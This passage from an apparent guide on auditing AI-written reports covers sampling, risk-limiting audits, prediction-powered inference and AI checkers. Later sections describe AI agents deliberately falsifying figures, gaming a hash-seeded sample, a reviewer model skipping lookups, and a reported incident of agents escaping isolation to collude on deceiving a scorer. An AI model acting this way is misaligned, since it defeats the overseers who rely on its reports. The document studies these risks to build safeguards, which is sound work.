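One approach is to visit hospitals that show warning signs, such as missing forms or many departures from the trial's rules. Stenning, Cragg and colleagues (2018), in *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials*, tested this in three British cancer trials. Each time a trial team picked a hospital because of its warning signs, monitors also visited a similar hospital with few or none. Across 42 pairs, they found at least one new serious problem at 88% of the flagged hospitals and 81% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

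If the monitors had visited only the flagged hospitals, they would have found serious problems almost every time and might have concluded that the warning signs worked very well. Their visits to the other hospitals showed that the signs hardly worked at all.

The result depended on what counted as serious. Many of the problems were delays in asking patients to renew their consent after minor changes to the information about side effects. A committee that didn't know which hospitals were flagged had recommended a second analysis that excluded these delays. In that analysis, monitors found serious problems at 86% of the flagged hospitals and 60% of the others, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The warning signs were therefore somewhat informative, but a reviewer who checked only the flagged hospitals would have missed serious problems at more than half of the others.

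Other researchers have asked whether checking everything is worth the cost. Andersen, Byrjalsen and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of source data verification on data quality in clinical trials*, compared patient data that monitors had checked completely with patient data they had checked in part. Complete checking lowered the error rate by only 0.26 percentage points. Andersen and colleagues calculated that monitors had to check about 370 data points to avoid one error.

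More recently, a trial of treatments for severe COVID-19 relied on a short daily checklist, automatic transfer of some data, and central monitoring instead of source checks. One of the funders insisted on source checks after the trial had closed all its treatment groups. Abbasi, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification* that monitors went through 23% of the forms and changed 1,234 of 340,532 entries, or 0.36%. None of the trial's conclusions changed. The work took 61,073 hours and cost $6.1 million, or about 50 hours and $5,000 for each changed entry.

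These low error rates come from trials with trained staff and established procedures, and the COVID-19 trial had put unusual effort into recording data correctly. The rates suggest that complete checking adds little when the data are already good, but a reviewer doesn't know whether the figures in an AI-written report are good before checking a sample.

The studies also count only the errors that monitors noticed. *Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research*, a literature review, found no absolute measure of how accurately monitors check data. It warns against reducing the checks without knowing how many critical problems would go undetected. Tests for implausible values cannot replace source checks either. In *Effectiveness of remote risk-based monitoring*, about 40% of the errors in critical data could be found only by comparing the data with the source.

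### Audits that can stop at any time

The sample sizes in the previous section are valid only if the reviewer sticks to them. Suppose a reviewer plans 148 checks with no errors allowed, finds an error, and then extends the sample to 300 checks and allows two errors. Under either plan alone, a report with 200 wrong figures would pass only about 5% of the time. Switching plans gives the report a second chance to pass, which raises the probability to about 9%.

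In a *risk-limiting audit*, which the statistician Philip Stark introduced in 2008, election officials compare randomly chosen paper ballots or batches of ballots with the reported result. They stop once they have strong evidence that the reported winner won, or once they have counted every ballot. If the reported result is wrong, the audit has only a small, fixed chance of confirming it.

*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) adapted the idea to company accounts. Unlike votes, transactions differ in value, and auditors usually want to know how much of the money is misstated, not just whether a claim is true. PwC funded the research, which is meant for auditors who don't know how far to trust their AI system's predictions of which transactions are wrong.

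The quantity they estimate is the *weighted misstatement*, m*:

m* = the sum of π(i) × f(i) over all transactions

Here π(i) is the transaction's share of the total reported value, and f(i) is the share of the transaction that is misstated. A transaction of $4 million in a total of $100 million has π = 0.04. If its true value is $3 million, f = 0.25, and it adds 0.01 to m*. The auditor chooses how precise the estimate of m* should be, for example a range five percentage points wide with 95% confidence, and keeps checking transactions until the range is that narrow.

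To find the range, the auditor plays an imaginary betting game for each possible value of m*. To test 10%, for example, the auditor starts with $1 and bets that the true misstatement is lower. If it is 10%, the bets are fair, so the auditor neither gains nor loses on average. By Ville's inequality, someone who starts with $1 in a fair game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. If the auditor reaches $20, the game was probably not fair, and the auditor rules out 10%.

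After each check, the auditor's money is multiplied by

1 + λ × (Z − μ)

- Z is the result of the check, f(i) × π(i), divided by the transaction's selection probability. This is inverse-probability weighting again.
- μ is the average value of Z if the claim is true. It starts at 10% and falls as the auditor finds some of the misstated money.
- λ is the stake. It is negative for a bet that the misstatement is lower than claimed and positive for a bet that it is higher.

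An auditor draws four transactions from accounts worth $100 million, with a stake of −1. The chance of drawing a transaction is proportional to its reported value, and the auditor never draws the same one twice.

| Draw | Transaction | Z | μ | Multiply by | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 million, correct | 0 | 0.10 | 1.10 | $1.10 |
| 2 | $1 million, correct | 0 | 0.10 | 1.10 | $1.21 |
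| 3 | $4 million, really $3 million | 0.2425 | 0.10 | 0.8575 | $1.04 |
| 4 | $3 million, correct | 0 | 0.09 | 1.09 | $1.13 |

Before the third draw, $97 million of transactions were left, so the $4 million transaction had a 4 in 97 chance of selection. Its Z is 0.25 × 0.04 ÷ (4/97), or 0.2425. This is more than the 0.10 expected if the claim is true, so the auditor loses money. The auditor has also found $1 million of misstatement. If the claim that $10 million is misstated is true, the other $9 million must be in the remaining transactions, so μ falls to 0.09.

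If every later transaction is correct, the auditor will have more than $20 after the 38th draw and can then rule out a misstatement of 10%. Without the error in the third draw, 32 draws would have been enough. A riskier stake of −1.11 would have reached $20 after 29 correct draws, the same number as in discovery sampling. But with that stake, an auditor whose first transaction was completely false would lose everything and could never rule out the 10% misstatement. Shekhar and colleagues adjust the stake after each draw, using the results so far.

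A computer plays the same game against many other values of m*, such as 1%, 2% and 3%, betting upwards against values that seem too low. After each draw, the values it has not ruled out form the range, and the series of these ranges is called a *confidence sequence*. With 95% confidence, every range in the sequence contains the true value, so the auditor can look at the results after each check and stop whenever the range is narrow enough. Simple arithmetic can narrow the range further. After the third draw above, the auditor has found $1 million misstated and has $93 million left to check, so m* must be between 1% and 94%.

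The reviewer of the example report can use the same method for figures that don't add up to a total. If every figure has the same weight, and f is 1 for a wrong figure and 0 for a correct one, then m* is the error rate.

### What a risk score adds

The auditor can also use a *risk score*, a prediction of what fraction of each transaction is misstated, which could come from an AI checker. With perfect scores, the auditor would select transactions in proportion to their value multiplied by their score. In the accounts above, if $10 million were misstated in total, the transaction that is wrong by $1 million would have a 1 in 10 chance of selection. Its Z would be 0.25 × 0.04 ÷ 0.1 = 0.10, the true misstated fraction of the accounts. Any other misstated transaction would give the same Z, so the results wouldn't vary.

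Real scores are less accurate. If a transaction has a very low score but is badly misstated, its Z is huge. The auditor must keep every stake small enough to survive such a result, which slows the audit. Shekhar and colleagues therefore recommend this kind of selection only when the auditor knows that the scores are close to the truth.

For other scores, they select transactions by value alone and use the score afterwards to correct for luck. If the transactions the auditor could have drawn have an average score of 10%, and the one drawn has a score of 30%, that transaction is unusually risky. A high misstatement is then less surprising, so the method adjusts the result downwards. It adjusts the result upwards when the transaction is unusually safe. These adjustments average to zero even if the score is inaccurate, so they can't bias the estimate.

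The size of the adjustment depends on how well the score has predicted the results so far. If it has predicted them well, the adjustments cancel much of the random variation and the auditor can stop sooner. If the score is useless, the adjustments shrink towards zero and the auditor needs about as many checks as without a score. A bad score wastes some effort, but the range still has 95% confidence.

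Shekhar and colleagues tested the method on simulated accounts with either a few large transactions and many small ones, or the reverse. They aimed for a range five percentage points wide. Selecting transactions by value required far fewer checks than giving each one the same chance of selection. Without the arithmetic limits on the range, selecting with equal chances required checking nearly every transaction. Using scores within 10% of the truth reduced the number of checks further. When they mixed the true values with random noise, the savings shrank as the noise increased.

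They also used a dataset of about 21,600 house sales in the Seattle area, treating the prices as reported values and inventing the misstatements. They trained one model to generate the misstatements from features such as the number of bedrooms, and simpler models to predict them. The two sets of predictions had correlations of 0.71 and 0.82 with the invented misstatements. Both sets reduced the number of checks, and the set with the higher correlation reduced it more. Real errors in an AI-written report may be much harder to predict from such features, in which case the reviewer would save fewer checks.

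## Using AI checkers to screen figures

A reviewer can use a risk score to decide which figures to check. An AI checker can do the checking itself. It opens the source or reruns the script, compares the result with the report and flags figures that seem wrong. It can do this for all 10,000 figures in the example report, while a person has time for 300. If the checker is accurate enough, there seems to be no reason to draw a sample.

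Some test results support that view. *FinVerBench* (2026) gave AI models company financial statements, some of them with planted errors. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, found all 62 errors that were visible in the statements and raised no false alarms on 43 clean statements. A program with fixed rules raised no false alarms either, but it missed errors that its rules didn't cover.

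The conditions were favourable, however. The statements gave unrounded amounts, so even a small change to one line could leave a discrepancy with the others. The score also excludes three planted errors that were impossible to detect from the statements. Other models raised false alarms, usually after doing the arithmetic correctly. The simplified statements omitted some lines, so the visible ones didn't add up, and the models flagged the gap as an accounting error.

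An AI checker may therefore be nearly perfect on one kind of document and much worse on another. To find out how well it did on a particular report, somebody has to check some of its work.

### Checking what the checker passed

In the usual arrangement, the AI checker reads everything, people check what it flags, and they also check a random sample of what it passed. Suppose 100 of the example report's 10,000 figures are wrong. The checker flags 500 figures and catches 80 of the 100:

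| | Wrong | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 420 | 500 |
| Passed | 20 | 9,480 | 9,500 |

Screening figures with an AI checker is a good way to find errors. Nearly one in six flagged figures is wrong, compared with one in 100 overall, so 500 random checks would find only about five errors. But checking all 500 flags at ten minutes each would take 83 hours, and the reviewer has 50. Flags may be quicker to check if the checker shows the source next to the figure. At five minutes each, they would take 42 hours and leave time for about 50 other checks.

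The 20 errors among the 9,500 passed figures are much harder to find. A random sample of 100 passed figures has only about a 19% chance of including at least one error, and the reviewer would need to check about 1,320 to have a 95% chance. If all 100 are correct, the reviewer can only rule out there being more than about 280 errors among the passed figures, which is 14 times the true number.

A random sample of the passed figures is worth checking even if it will probably contain no errors, because the flags don't show how many errors the checker missed. Suppose the report had 480 wrong figures and the checker caught the same 80. Reviewers would still confirm 80 of the 500 flags, although 400 errors had passed. A random sample of 100 passed figures would include at least one of those errors about 99% of the time. The sample is too small to find a few stray errors, but it can show that the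 checker has missed a large number.

The reviewer can choose the size of the spot check based on the ministry's limit of 200 wrong figures. If people correct every error among the figures the AI checker flagged, finding no errors in a random sample of 140 figures it passed is enough to show that fewer than 200 wrong figures remain. The researchers who estimated that 3.2% of AI-approved cardiology claims were wrong used the same kind of sample.

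### Correcting the checker's count

The checker flagged 5% of the figures, but only 1% are wrong. People's checks of a random sample can correct this kind of bias through *prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in the journal *Science* in 2023. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula for an AI checker:

estimated error rate = p̂ − (1/m) × the sum of (Ŷ − Y) over the m figures that a person checked

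- p̂ is the share of all figures that the AI checker flags.
- m is the number of randomly chosen figures that a person has also checked.
- Ŷ is 1 if the AI checker flagged the figure and 0 if it didn't.
- Y is 1 if the person found the figure wrong and 0 if it was correct.

Suppose a person checks 300 random figures and finds three wrong, while the AI checker flagged 15 of them. The checker's rate was too high by (15 − 3) ÷ 300, or 4 percentage points. Subtracting that from the checker's 5% gives an estimate of 1%. This estimate is right on average, however inaccurate the checker is.

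Any single estimate can still be far off. If the 300 figures happened to include 18 flagged ones instead of 15, with the same three errors, the estimate would be 0%, and with 12 flagged figures it would be 2%. The person found three errors each time, so the checker's false alarms have made the estimate less reliable than the person's own count.

According to the paper's variance formula, if errors are rare, the correction improves on the human checks alone only when the checker makes fewer mistakes (false alarms plus misses) than there are wrong figures. Here the checker made 440 mistakes, and the report has 100 wrong figures.

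A refinement called PPI++ estimates from the data how much weight, between 0 and 1, to give the checker's verdicts. According to *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), the weight is near 0 when the checker adds no information, and in large samples the method never does worse than human checks alone. In the example, the best weight is about 0.16.

The reviewer can also use the flags earlier, to divide the figures into two strata and sample each one separately. The table shows how far the estimated number of wrong figures would typically be from the true 100, using 300 human checks in every case:

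| Method | Checker with 420 false alarms | Checker with 20 false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Human checks alone | 57 | 57 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 117 | 36 |
| The same with the best weight | 53 | 34 |
| Separate samples of flagged and passed figures | 35 | 27 |

Separate samples do best with either checker. The last row assumes the best split of the 300 checks, which is 89 flagged and 211 passed figures for the first checker, and 25 flagged and 275 passed figures for the second. A reviewer who guesses the split will do somewhat worse.

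Rare errors are difficult for these methods. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that a related correction has the greatest advantage over human checks when about half the items are wrong. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges* describes evidence that prediction-powered inference performs poorly with very few human labels, and its software requires at least 15. Fifteen labels would be far too few for the charging report, since even 300 random checks include only about three errors.

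Another approach is to work out how many flags an acceptable report should produce. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses this formula:

highest acceptable flag rate = F + (T − F) × tolerable error rate

F is the share of correct figures that the checker flags, and T is the share of wrong figures that it flags. In the example, F is 4.2% and T is 80%. With a tolerable error rate of 2%, the limit on the share of figures flagged is about 5.8%, so the report passes with 5% flagged. But the result depends heavily on F. If F were 3.2%, the same 5% would imply that about 2.3% of the figures were wrong, and the report should fail. A reviewer therefore needs precise values of F and T, and has to measure them again after switching to another checker or a different kind of report.

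### How many errors checkers miss

It is easier to measure how often a checker's flags are right than how many errors it misses. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in published AI papers, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations. People reviewed 316 of its flags and confirmed 263, or 83%. To measure misses, the researchers planted 90 mistakes in copies of their own papers, and the checker found only 60% of them.

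Older models did much worse on a harder test. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) collected 91 errors that had led authors to correct or retract their papers. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o3, found 21% of them, and only 6% of its flags matched a known error. In eight runs on the same papers, models rarely found the same errors twice. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these numbers are mainly useful as history.

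*Beyond fabrication*, a more recent study of figures in AI-written papers, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to judge hand-labelled numbers using the same evidence the labellers saw. It accepted 95% of the traceable numbers, but also 19 of the 53 unsupported ones. All 19 were real values from the wrong place. It rejected the six unsupported numbers that were missing from the files.

Combining the AI model with the researchers' rule-based checker worked better. Of the 52 numbers that both accepted, 51 (98%) were traceable. The test used 129 numbers, so the combination settled only about 40% of them and left the rest for people to check. The two methods also aren't fully independent, because the rule-based checker chose the file entries that the model was given.

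*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) tested an AI auditor in three studies, on scientific results, data and code, and compared it with fixed rules in the first two. Dong preregistered all three, fixing the hypotheses and methods before running the models.

The first study used 74 correct reports and 74 faulty ones, each with its code, a run log and a results file. In 49 of the faulty reports, the documents contradicted each other. In the other 25, Dong had changed the result everywhere it appeared, either multiplying it by 1,000 or shifting it by 5%. The rules caught all 49 contradictions but none of the other 25 faults. The AI auditor caught 23 of those 25, usually by working out the answer from the code. For example, one report gave a value of 1,000, and the auditor calculated that it should be 1. Dong judged that two of the 23 flags rested on wrong calculations and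 were correct only by luck.

The data study used small tables of physical measurements, half of them with a planted fault:

| | Faulty tables caught, of 140 | Clean tables flagged, of 140 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 92 | 0 |
| AI auditor | 65 | 4 |
| Either one | 112 | 4 |

The auditor was best at finding faults that required some understanding of the data. In one table, it flagged a mean atomic radius of 1.6 picometres as impossible for a material whose atoms' radii spanned 135 picometres. Dong had converted that value to another unit without changing the label. But the auditor caught none of the 20 tables with duplicated rows and none of the 20 in which he had shuffled a column. It missed every fault that required comparing many rows, although a program can find duplicated rows easily.

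On scientific code, the wording of the task greatly affected how many programs the auditor flagged. Each program was meant to solve one step of a research problem. When the instructions began with the whole problem, the auditor flagged 88% of the defective programs, but also 69% of the correct ones, sometimes because a program didn't solve the rest of the problem. After Dong rewrote the instructions to focus on the step, it flagged 73% of the defective programs and 36% of the correct ones. These percentages count a program as flagged if any of eight readings flagged it. With a single reading, they were 62% and 20%.

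A claim that a checker catches 88% of errors means little without its false alarm rate, since a checker that flagged everything would catch 100%. Some apparent false alarms are real errors. In the first study, the auditor flagged 12 of the 74 reports meant to be clean, and Dong found that eight of those flags identified real defects he had introduced by accident, such as a wrong unit label. He used small documents and mostly artificial faults, so the percentages may not apply to a 10,000-figure report.

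### Errors that several models miss

An AI checker can miss the same errors as the agent that wrote the report. Suppose the documentation for the charger register is ambiguous and the agent counts chargers in company car parks as public. A checker that reads the same documentation may count them the same way and pass every figure that depends on that count.

Adding checkers helps less when they miss the same errors. If two checkers each miss 20 of 100 wrong figures and their misses are unrelated, only about four wrong figures will get past both. But if 15 of the errors come from documentation that misleads both checkers, each will miss those 15 and five others, so at least 15 will get past both.

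Comparing the two checkers' flags won't reveal the 15 errors that fool both. If each checker finds 80 errors, they will have about 75 in common. Biologists count animals with a standard method for estimating a total from two overlapping lists, which multiplies the lengths of the lists and divides by the overlap. Here it gives 80 × 80 ÷ 75, or about 85 errors, which leaves out the 15 that both checkers miss. A person who checks a random sample with the register's owner could find them.

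Running the same AI checker again reveals little about whether its judgments are right. *Beyond fabrication* had Claude Opus 5.5 judge the research integrity of 30 submissions that GPT-6 Astra had already judged. GPT-6 Astra had passed six, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12. Each model was very consistent when it repeated its own judgments, but the two disagreed on whether eight of the submissions should pass. Nobody has examined the disagreements to see which model was right more often. The models also ran in different software, which may explain part of the difference.

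Claude Opus 5.5 was more lenient than GPT-6 Astra towards every group of agents, especially those from its own developer, Anthropic. The share of criteria it marked as failed was 8.6 percentage points lower than GPT-6 Astra's for Anthropic's agents, 2.2 points lower for OpenAI's and 3.8 points lower for the others. This could be favouritism, but differences of this size could also arise by chance in such a small sample.

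Dong's results are mixed. When the model that had written the scientific code also audited it, it caught 47 percentage points fewer defective programs than the other company's model did. In a separate test on general-purpose code, he compared the other company's model with a stronger model from the same company as the one that wrote the code. The stronger model caught 26 points fewer defects when only serious objections counted, but 25 points more when any objection counted. Much of the gap between two checkers may therefore reflect how readily they object rather than how well they detect defects.

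Letting several models vote doesn't necessarily help. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), models scored texts against written criteria. A panel of three language models was never more accurate than the best single judge, and on one dataset it was 12.8 percentage points worse. The comparison somewhat favours the single judge, because the researchers picked the best one using the same data. Scoring texts is also a different task from checking figures.

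A checker from another developer is still a sensible choice, particularly alongside fixed rules, which fail in different ways from an AI checker. Research on AI control looks for ways to use AI systems safely even if they may be working against their users. Some of it studies a related arrangement, in which a weaker but trusted model chooses where to use a limited number of human checks.

### When the checker decides not to look

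An AI checker that can open every source won't necessarily do so. Lijo (2026) tested this in *Counting the Bandages* with short briefs on companies' finances. Each brief contained nine figures from quarterly reports, three for each of three companies. Some briefs had one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong quarter or another company. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one line of one company's accounts at a time, and the software counted its lookups.

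Lijo told the reviewer how often the drafting system made errors and gave it a cost for each lookup and for each error it missed. By those costs, checking was worthwhile only if the error rate was above 4.5%. He then gave it 40 drafts, 12 of which contained an error, so the true rate was 30%:

| What the reviewer was told | Average difference in lookups | Briefs with an error after review |
|---|---|---|
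| 30% of drafts contain an error | – | 0 of 40 |
| 3% of drafts contain an error | 7.2 fewer | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
| 3%, with a warning that the record was unverified | 7.0 fewer | 7 of 40 (17.5%) |

When Lijo gave the reviewer the 3% figure, it looked up nothing for 29 of the 40 briefs and missed nine of the 12 errors. The warning hardly helped, because in 26 of the 40 reviews that included it, the reviewer described the 3% as unverified and then checked nothing.

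The reviewer missed errors because it looked up too few lines, not because it was unable to correct them. It corrected an error every time it looked up a line that exposed one. In a separate test, the reviewer caught 32% of planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine.

For the charging report, the reviewer should therefore ask for a log of the sources the AI checker opened, recorded by the system that ran it. If the log shows that the checker opened the sources for only 2,000 figures, it checked only 2,000, even if it gave a verdict on all 10,000. The checker's instructions should also leave out the agent's track record. Lijo cites a study of AI code reviewers in which removing misleading descriptions restored their ability to find problems, but a warning did not.

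Lijo tested a single model, which was following costs written into its instructions, so another model or prompt might produce different behaviour. Planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones. The reviewer was best at spotting errors that replaced a figure with another company's, which made the same number appear twice in the brief. Lijo had planned to compare planted errors with natural ones, but the drafting model, Claude Haiku 5.5, made no errors in 140 briefs. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the share of its briefs that contain an error is about 2.1%. The uncertainty is larger than this bound suggests, because the briefs came from only 20 sets of company reports and weren't independent.

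### Errors that leave no trace in the documents

Even a checker that opens every source can only use what the sources contain. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) examined this problem in a simulation of the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income US households buy food. From October 2027, states must pay part of the benefits themselves if at least 6% of the money they pay out is in error. One way to avoid this is to check cases before paying.

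The simulation used official records of errors in real cases. An AI checker could detect that a caseworker had copied a wage incorrectly from a pay slip, but not that an applicant had income from a job they never mentioned. Chohlas-Wood assumed that the AI would flag 80% of the errors visible in the documents and that 80% of its flags would be correct. He assumed that staff would need five minutes to check a flag and would correct 80% of the real errors they checked. Under these assumptions, staff would correct at most 64% of the visible errors by checking AI flags. Without a flag, staff would need ten minutes to search one part of a case, such as earned income, and would have a 50% chance of correcting the errors there.

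Of the 48 mainland states and Washington, D.C., 27 started at or above the 6% limit. The simulation counted how many each method could bring below it:

| Method | Below 6%, of 27 |
|---|---|
| AI flags alone | 19 |
| Ordinary review of the riskiest cases | 25 |
| AI flags first, then ordinary review of cases without flags | 26 |

In Massachusetts, staff ran out of AI flags to check while the error rate was still above the limit. Ordinary review could lower it further, because a person could find errors that the AI could not detect. But ordinary review is slow. Where both approaches met the limit, ordinary review alone typically took about seven times as much work as combining it with AI flags.

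The cost advantage comes partly from assuming that checking a flag takes half as long as an ordinary search and is more likely to succeed. When Chohlas-Wood varied the assumptions one at a time, the combination remained cheaper in most states. Depending on which kinds of error the AI could detect, the combination was enough in 25 to 27 states, while AI flags alone were enough in 14 to 27. These results come from a simulation, and nobody has yet measured how well an AI checker does on real SNAP cases.

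Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, offers a mathematical argument about what a checker cannot learn from documents alone. It concerns *calibration*, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with 99% confidence each time, and nobody knows the correct answers. Here are two possibilities:

1. 990 of the answers are right, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is zero.
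2. None of the answers are right, so the gap is 99 percentage points.

A second model that sees only the questions and answers has the same evidence in both cases, so it has to give the same estimate of the gap. An estimate of zero is wrong by 99 points in the second case. The best compromise, 49.5, is wrong by 49.5 points in both. Adding questions or using a more capable second model doesn't help, because the evidence is still the same in both cases. Telling the cases apart requires true labels, meaning answers that somebody has verified.

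The same reasoning applies to the charging report if the official register still lists chargers that no longer work. The AI checker would confirm that every figure matches the register whether or not the listed chargers work. To find out whether they work, someone has to visit a random sample of them or find independent records.

Wang's result is a worst case, however. It allows for a second model that is wrong about everything in the subject, which is unlikely for a good model on a familiar subject. It also applies only to checkers that are given just the questions and answers. A checker that opens the register or reruns a script gets new evidence, and can find many errors that the report alone would not reveal.

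A model's confidence can be useful even when it isn't calibrated. Wang tested three models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, and all three were right more often when their confidence was higher. If an AI checker behaves the same way, the reviewer can start with the flags with the highest confidence and find more of the real errors within the 50 hours.

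## Guarding against deliberate manipulation

Past error rates, risk scores and AI checkers help a reviewer guess where honest mistakes are. They help much less against deliberate manipulation, because the *producer* of a report (the AI agent that wrote it or a person using that agent) can choose to falsify a figure that looks ordinary and comes from a script with no recorded errors.

A producer may need to change only one figure to manipulate a result. For example, a city with 21.6 electric cars per charging point might win a grant if that figure were changed to 22.6. A random sample of 300 figures from all 10,000 has a 3% chance of including the changed one. If the sample contains no errors, it still supports an upper bound of about 1% on the share of figures that are wrong, wherever the producer put the errors, but it doesn't rule out a single altered figure.

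A good track record is also less reassuring when manipulation is possible. If nobody stood to gain from errors in an agent's first five reports, their accuracy is weak evidence that a sixth report, which decides who gets money, will be accurate.

Tracing all 50 headline figures back to the registers removes the best opportunity for manipulation. Automatic tests for contradictions make the other figures harder to manipulate. Suppose the producer wants one of the other 150 cities to look greener. If it changes only the share of cars that are electric, a program that recomputes the ratios will detect the mismatch. To avoid this, the producer also has to change the number of electric cars, the number per 1,000 residents and the number per charging point. Altering four figures instead of one raises the chance that 300 random checks include at least one altered figure from 3% to about 11%.

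### Fixing the report before drawing the sample

A random check works against a dishonest producer only if the steps happen in the right order:

1. The agent hands over the report, the list of figures, the provenance records, the data, the code and the logs.
2. The ministry fixes this package so that nobody can change it unnoticed, and records the time.
3. The reviewer writes down the sampling plan.
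4. The reviewer draws the sample, using randomness that the producer could not predict or influence.
5. The reviewer checks the chosen figures against the fixed package and outside sources.

A producer that learns the sample before step 2 can make those 300 figures correct and alter any of the other 9,700. The package must also include the provenance records, because a producer that supplies them after the draw needs to forge records only for the altered figures in the sample.

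The ministry can use a *cryptographic commitment*, a short code that ties it to one exact version of the package. The simplest kind is a hash of the whole package, like the hashes that the provenance records hold for single data files. Changing one digit in one table produces a completely different hash, and with a standard function such as SHA-256 there is no known practical way to make two different files with the same hash. The ministry publishes the hash or sends it to a timestamping service, which signs it with the date.

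A commitment can also keep confidential data secret until they are needed. The agent adds a random number to each of the 10,000 records, so that nobody can guess the contents from the hash, and hashes each record. It then hashes the results in pairs, and pairs of those results, until a single hash is left, which it publishes. After the draw, the agent reveals only the 300 chosen records. Each comes with up to 14 other hashes that link it to the published one, so the agent cannot substitute a different record.

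Colorado election officials draw samples for risk-limiting audits in a way that everyone can trust. Counties first upload their lists of ballots and hashes of their voting records. People then roll ten-sided dice at a public meeting to produce a 20-digit number, the *seed*. A published program turns the seed into a list of ballots to check, and anyone who runs it with the same seed gets the same list.

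The seed needs that many digits because a one-digit seed would allow only ten possible samples. If each contained 300 of the 10,000 figures in the charging report, about 74% of the figures would appear in none of them, and a producer with a copy of the program could work out which. The reviewer also has to accept the first roll, because rerolling until the sample looks convenient would make the choice predictable to anyone who knows the reviewer's preferences.

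A public draw also protects the reviewer, since a city that loses its grant could otherwise claim that the ministry picked its figures deliberately. Private dice rolls would be enough if only the ministry had to trust the result. If neither side trusts the other's dice, each can choose a secret number and publish a commitment to it. Both then reveal their numbers, and the sum is the seed. Neither side can steer the result, because each chooses before seeing the other's number. A side that refuses to reveal its number should lose by default.

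Seeding the sample with the report's own hash, rather than with dice, lets the producer control which figures are checked. Adding a space to the report changes the hash and therefore the sample. If 100 figures are wrong, about one sample in 21 will include none of them, so a program that keeps adding spaces will soon find a version that passes.

The seed and the list of chosen figures should also stay on systems the agent cannot reach. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents escaped from a closed test environment in July 2026. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

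### A test that catches any wrong product half the time

Sampling individual figures can easily miss one manipulated figure among 10,000. For some calculations, a different kind of random test is likely to expose even a single wrong number. The best-known example, which Rusins Freivalds published in 1977, checks whether two tables of numbers (matrices) were multiplied correctly.

Take these two small matrices, A and B, and the product that an agent reports:

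| A | B | Reported product | True product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 5, 6 | 19, 22 | 19, 22 |
| 3, 4 | 7, 8 | 43, **51** | 43, 50 |

The reviewer picks a random list of zeros and ones, one for each column. The reviewer multiplies B by this list and then A by the result, and compares the answer with the reported product multiplied by the same list. For a list of two numbers there are four possibilities:

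| Random list | A × (B × list) | Reported product × list | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Pass |
| 1, 0 | 19, 43 | 19, 43 | Pass |
| 0, 1 | 22, 50 | 22, **51** | Fail |
| 1, 1 | 41, 93 | 41, **94** | Fail |

The test catches the error in two of the four cases. For matrices of any size, it catches any error at least half the time. Suppose a column contains a wrong number, and the reviewer has already chosen the zeros and ones for all the other columns. Switching that column's choice from 0 to 1 changes the gap between the two sides by the size of the error. The gap therefore can't be zero for both choices, so at least one of them reveals the error.

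Each round uses a fresh list, so the chance of missing a wrong product at least halves every time. After ten rounds it is below one in 1,000, and after 20 it is below one in a million. Multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows and columns in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. A round of the test takes about three million, so 20 rounds take about 6% as many multiplications as redoing the work. If one of the million numbers in the product were wrong, checking 300 of them at random would have a 0.03% chance of finding it.

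The producer's skill makes no difference as long as the producer has to report the product before the reviewer picks the list. An agent that knew the list would be 1, 0 could change anything in the second column and still pass. This test depends on the same commitment that protects the sample in the charging report.

Most figures in the charging report have no such shortcut. If the agent had forecast electricity demand by multiplying a table of vehicles by a table of energy use, Freivalds' test could check the multiplication for all 200 cities at once. It would not reveal that somebody had altered the number of vehicles beforehand, so the reviewer would still have to look at the register.

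### Mixing random checks with follow-up questions

Reviewers often want to question an AI agent about its work and follow up on answers that sound wrong. This is useful, but a dishonest agent can steer the questioning. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) shows how a reviewer can ask such questions and keep a mathematical guarantee. In computer science, an *interactive proof* has a weak but careful verifier question a powerful prover that it doesn't trust.

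The running example is a conference schedule. A language model generates the claim that the schedule has no conflicts, and the organiser lists the requirements the schedule must meet, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once. The schedule, the records and the list then stay fixed. If the schedule breaks one of 100 requirements, checking one at random has a 1% chance of exposing the conflict, however persuasive the model's output is.

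Each passed check adds evidence. The organiser starts with a score of 1 and, after every pass, divides it by

1 − c × (1 − q)

where q is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the organiser carries out correctly, and c is the lowest chance that the organiser does carry it out correctly. When the score reaches 20, the organiser accepts the claim. A false claim has at most a 5% chance of ever getting that far. This follows from Ville's inequality, the same result that lets a financial auditor stop at any time.

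With q = 0.99 and c = 0.9, each pass divides the score by 0.991, so the organiser needs 332 passes. Checking all 100 requirements once would take far less time. The method draws with replacement, so it repeatedly checks the same requirements.

A claim about an error rate is easier to support. If the claim is that no more than 1% of the figures in the charging report are wrong, and it is false, each random check has at least a 1% chance of landing on a wrong figure. Again, 332 passes are enough to support the claim, even if the reviewer recognises only 90% of the wrong figures. A perfect reviewer would need 299. The same reviewer would need about 30,000 checks, three times the number of figures, to support a claim that the report contains no wrong figures.

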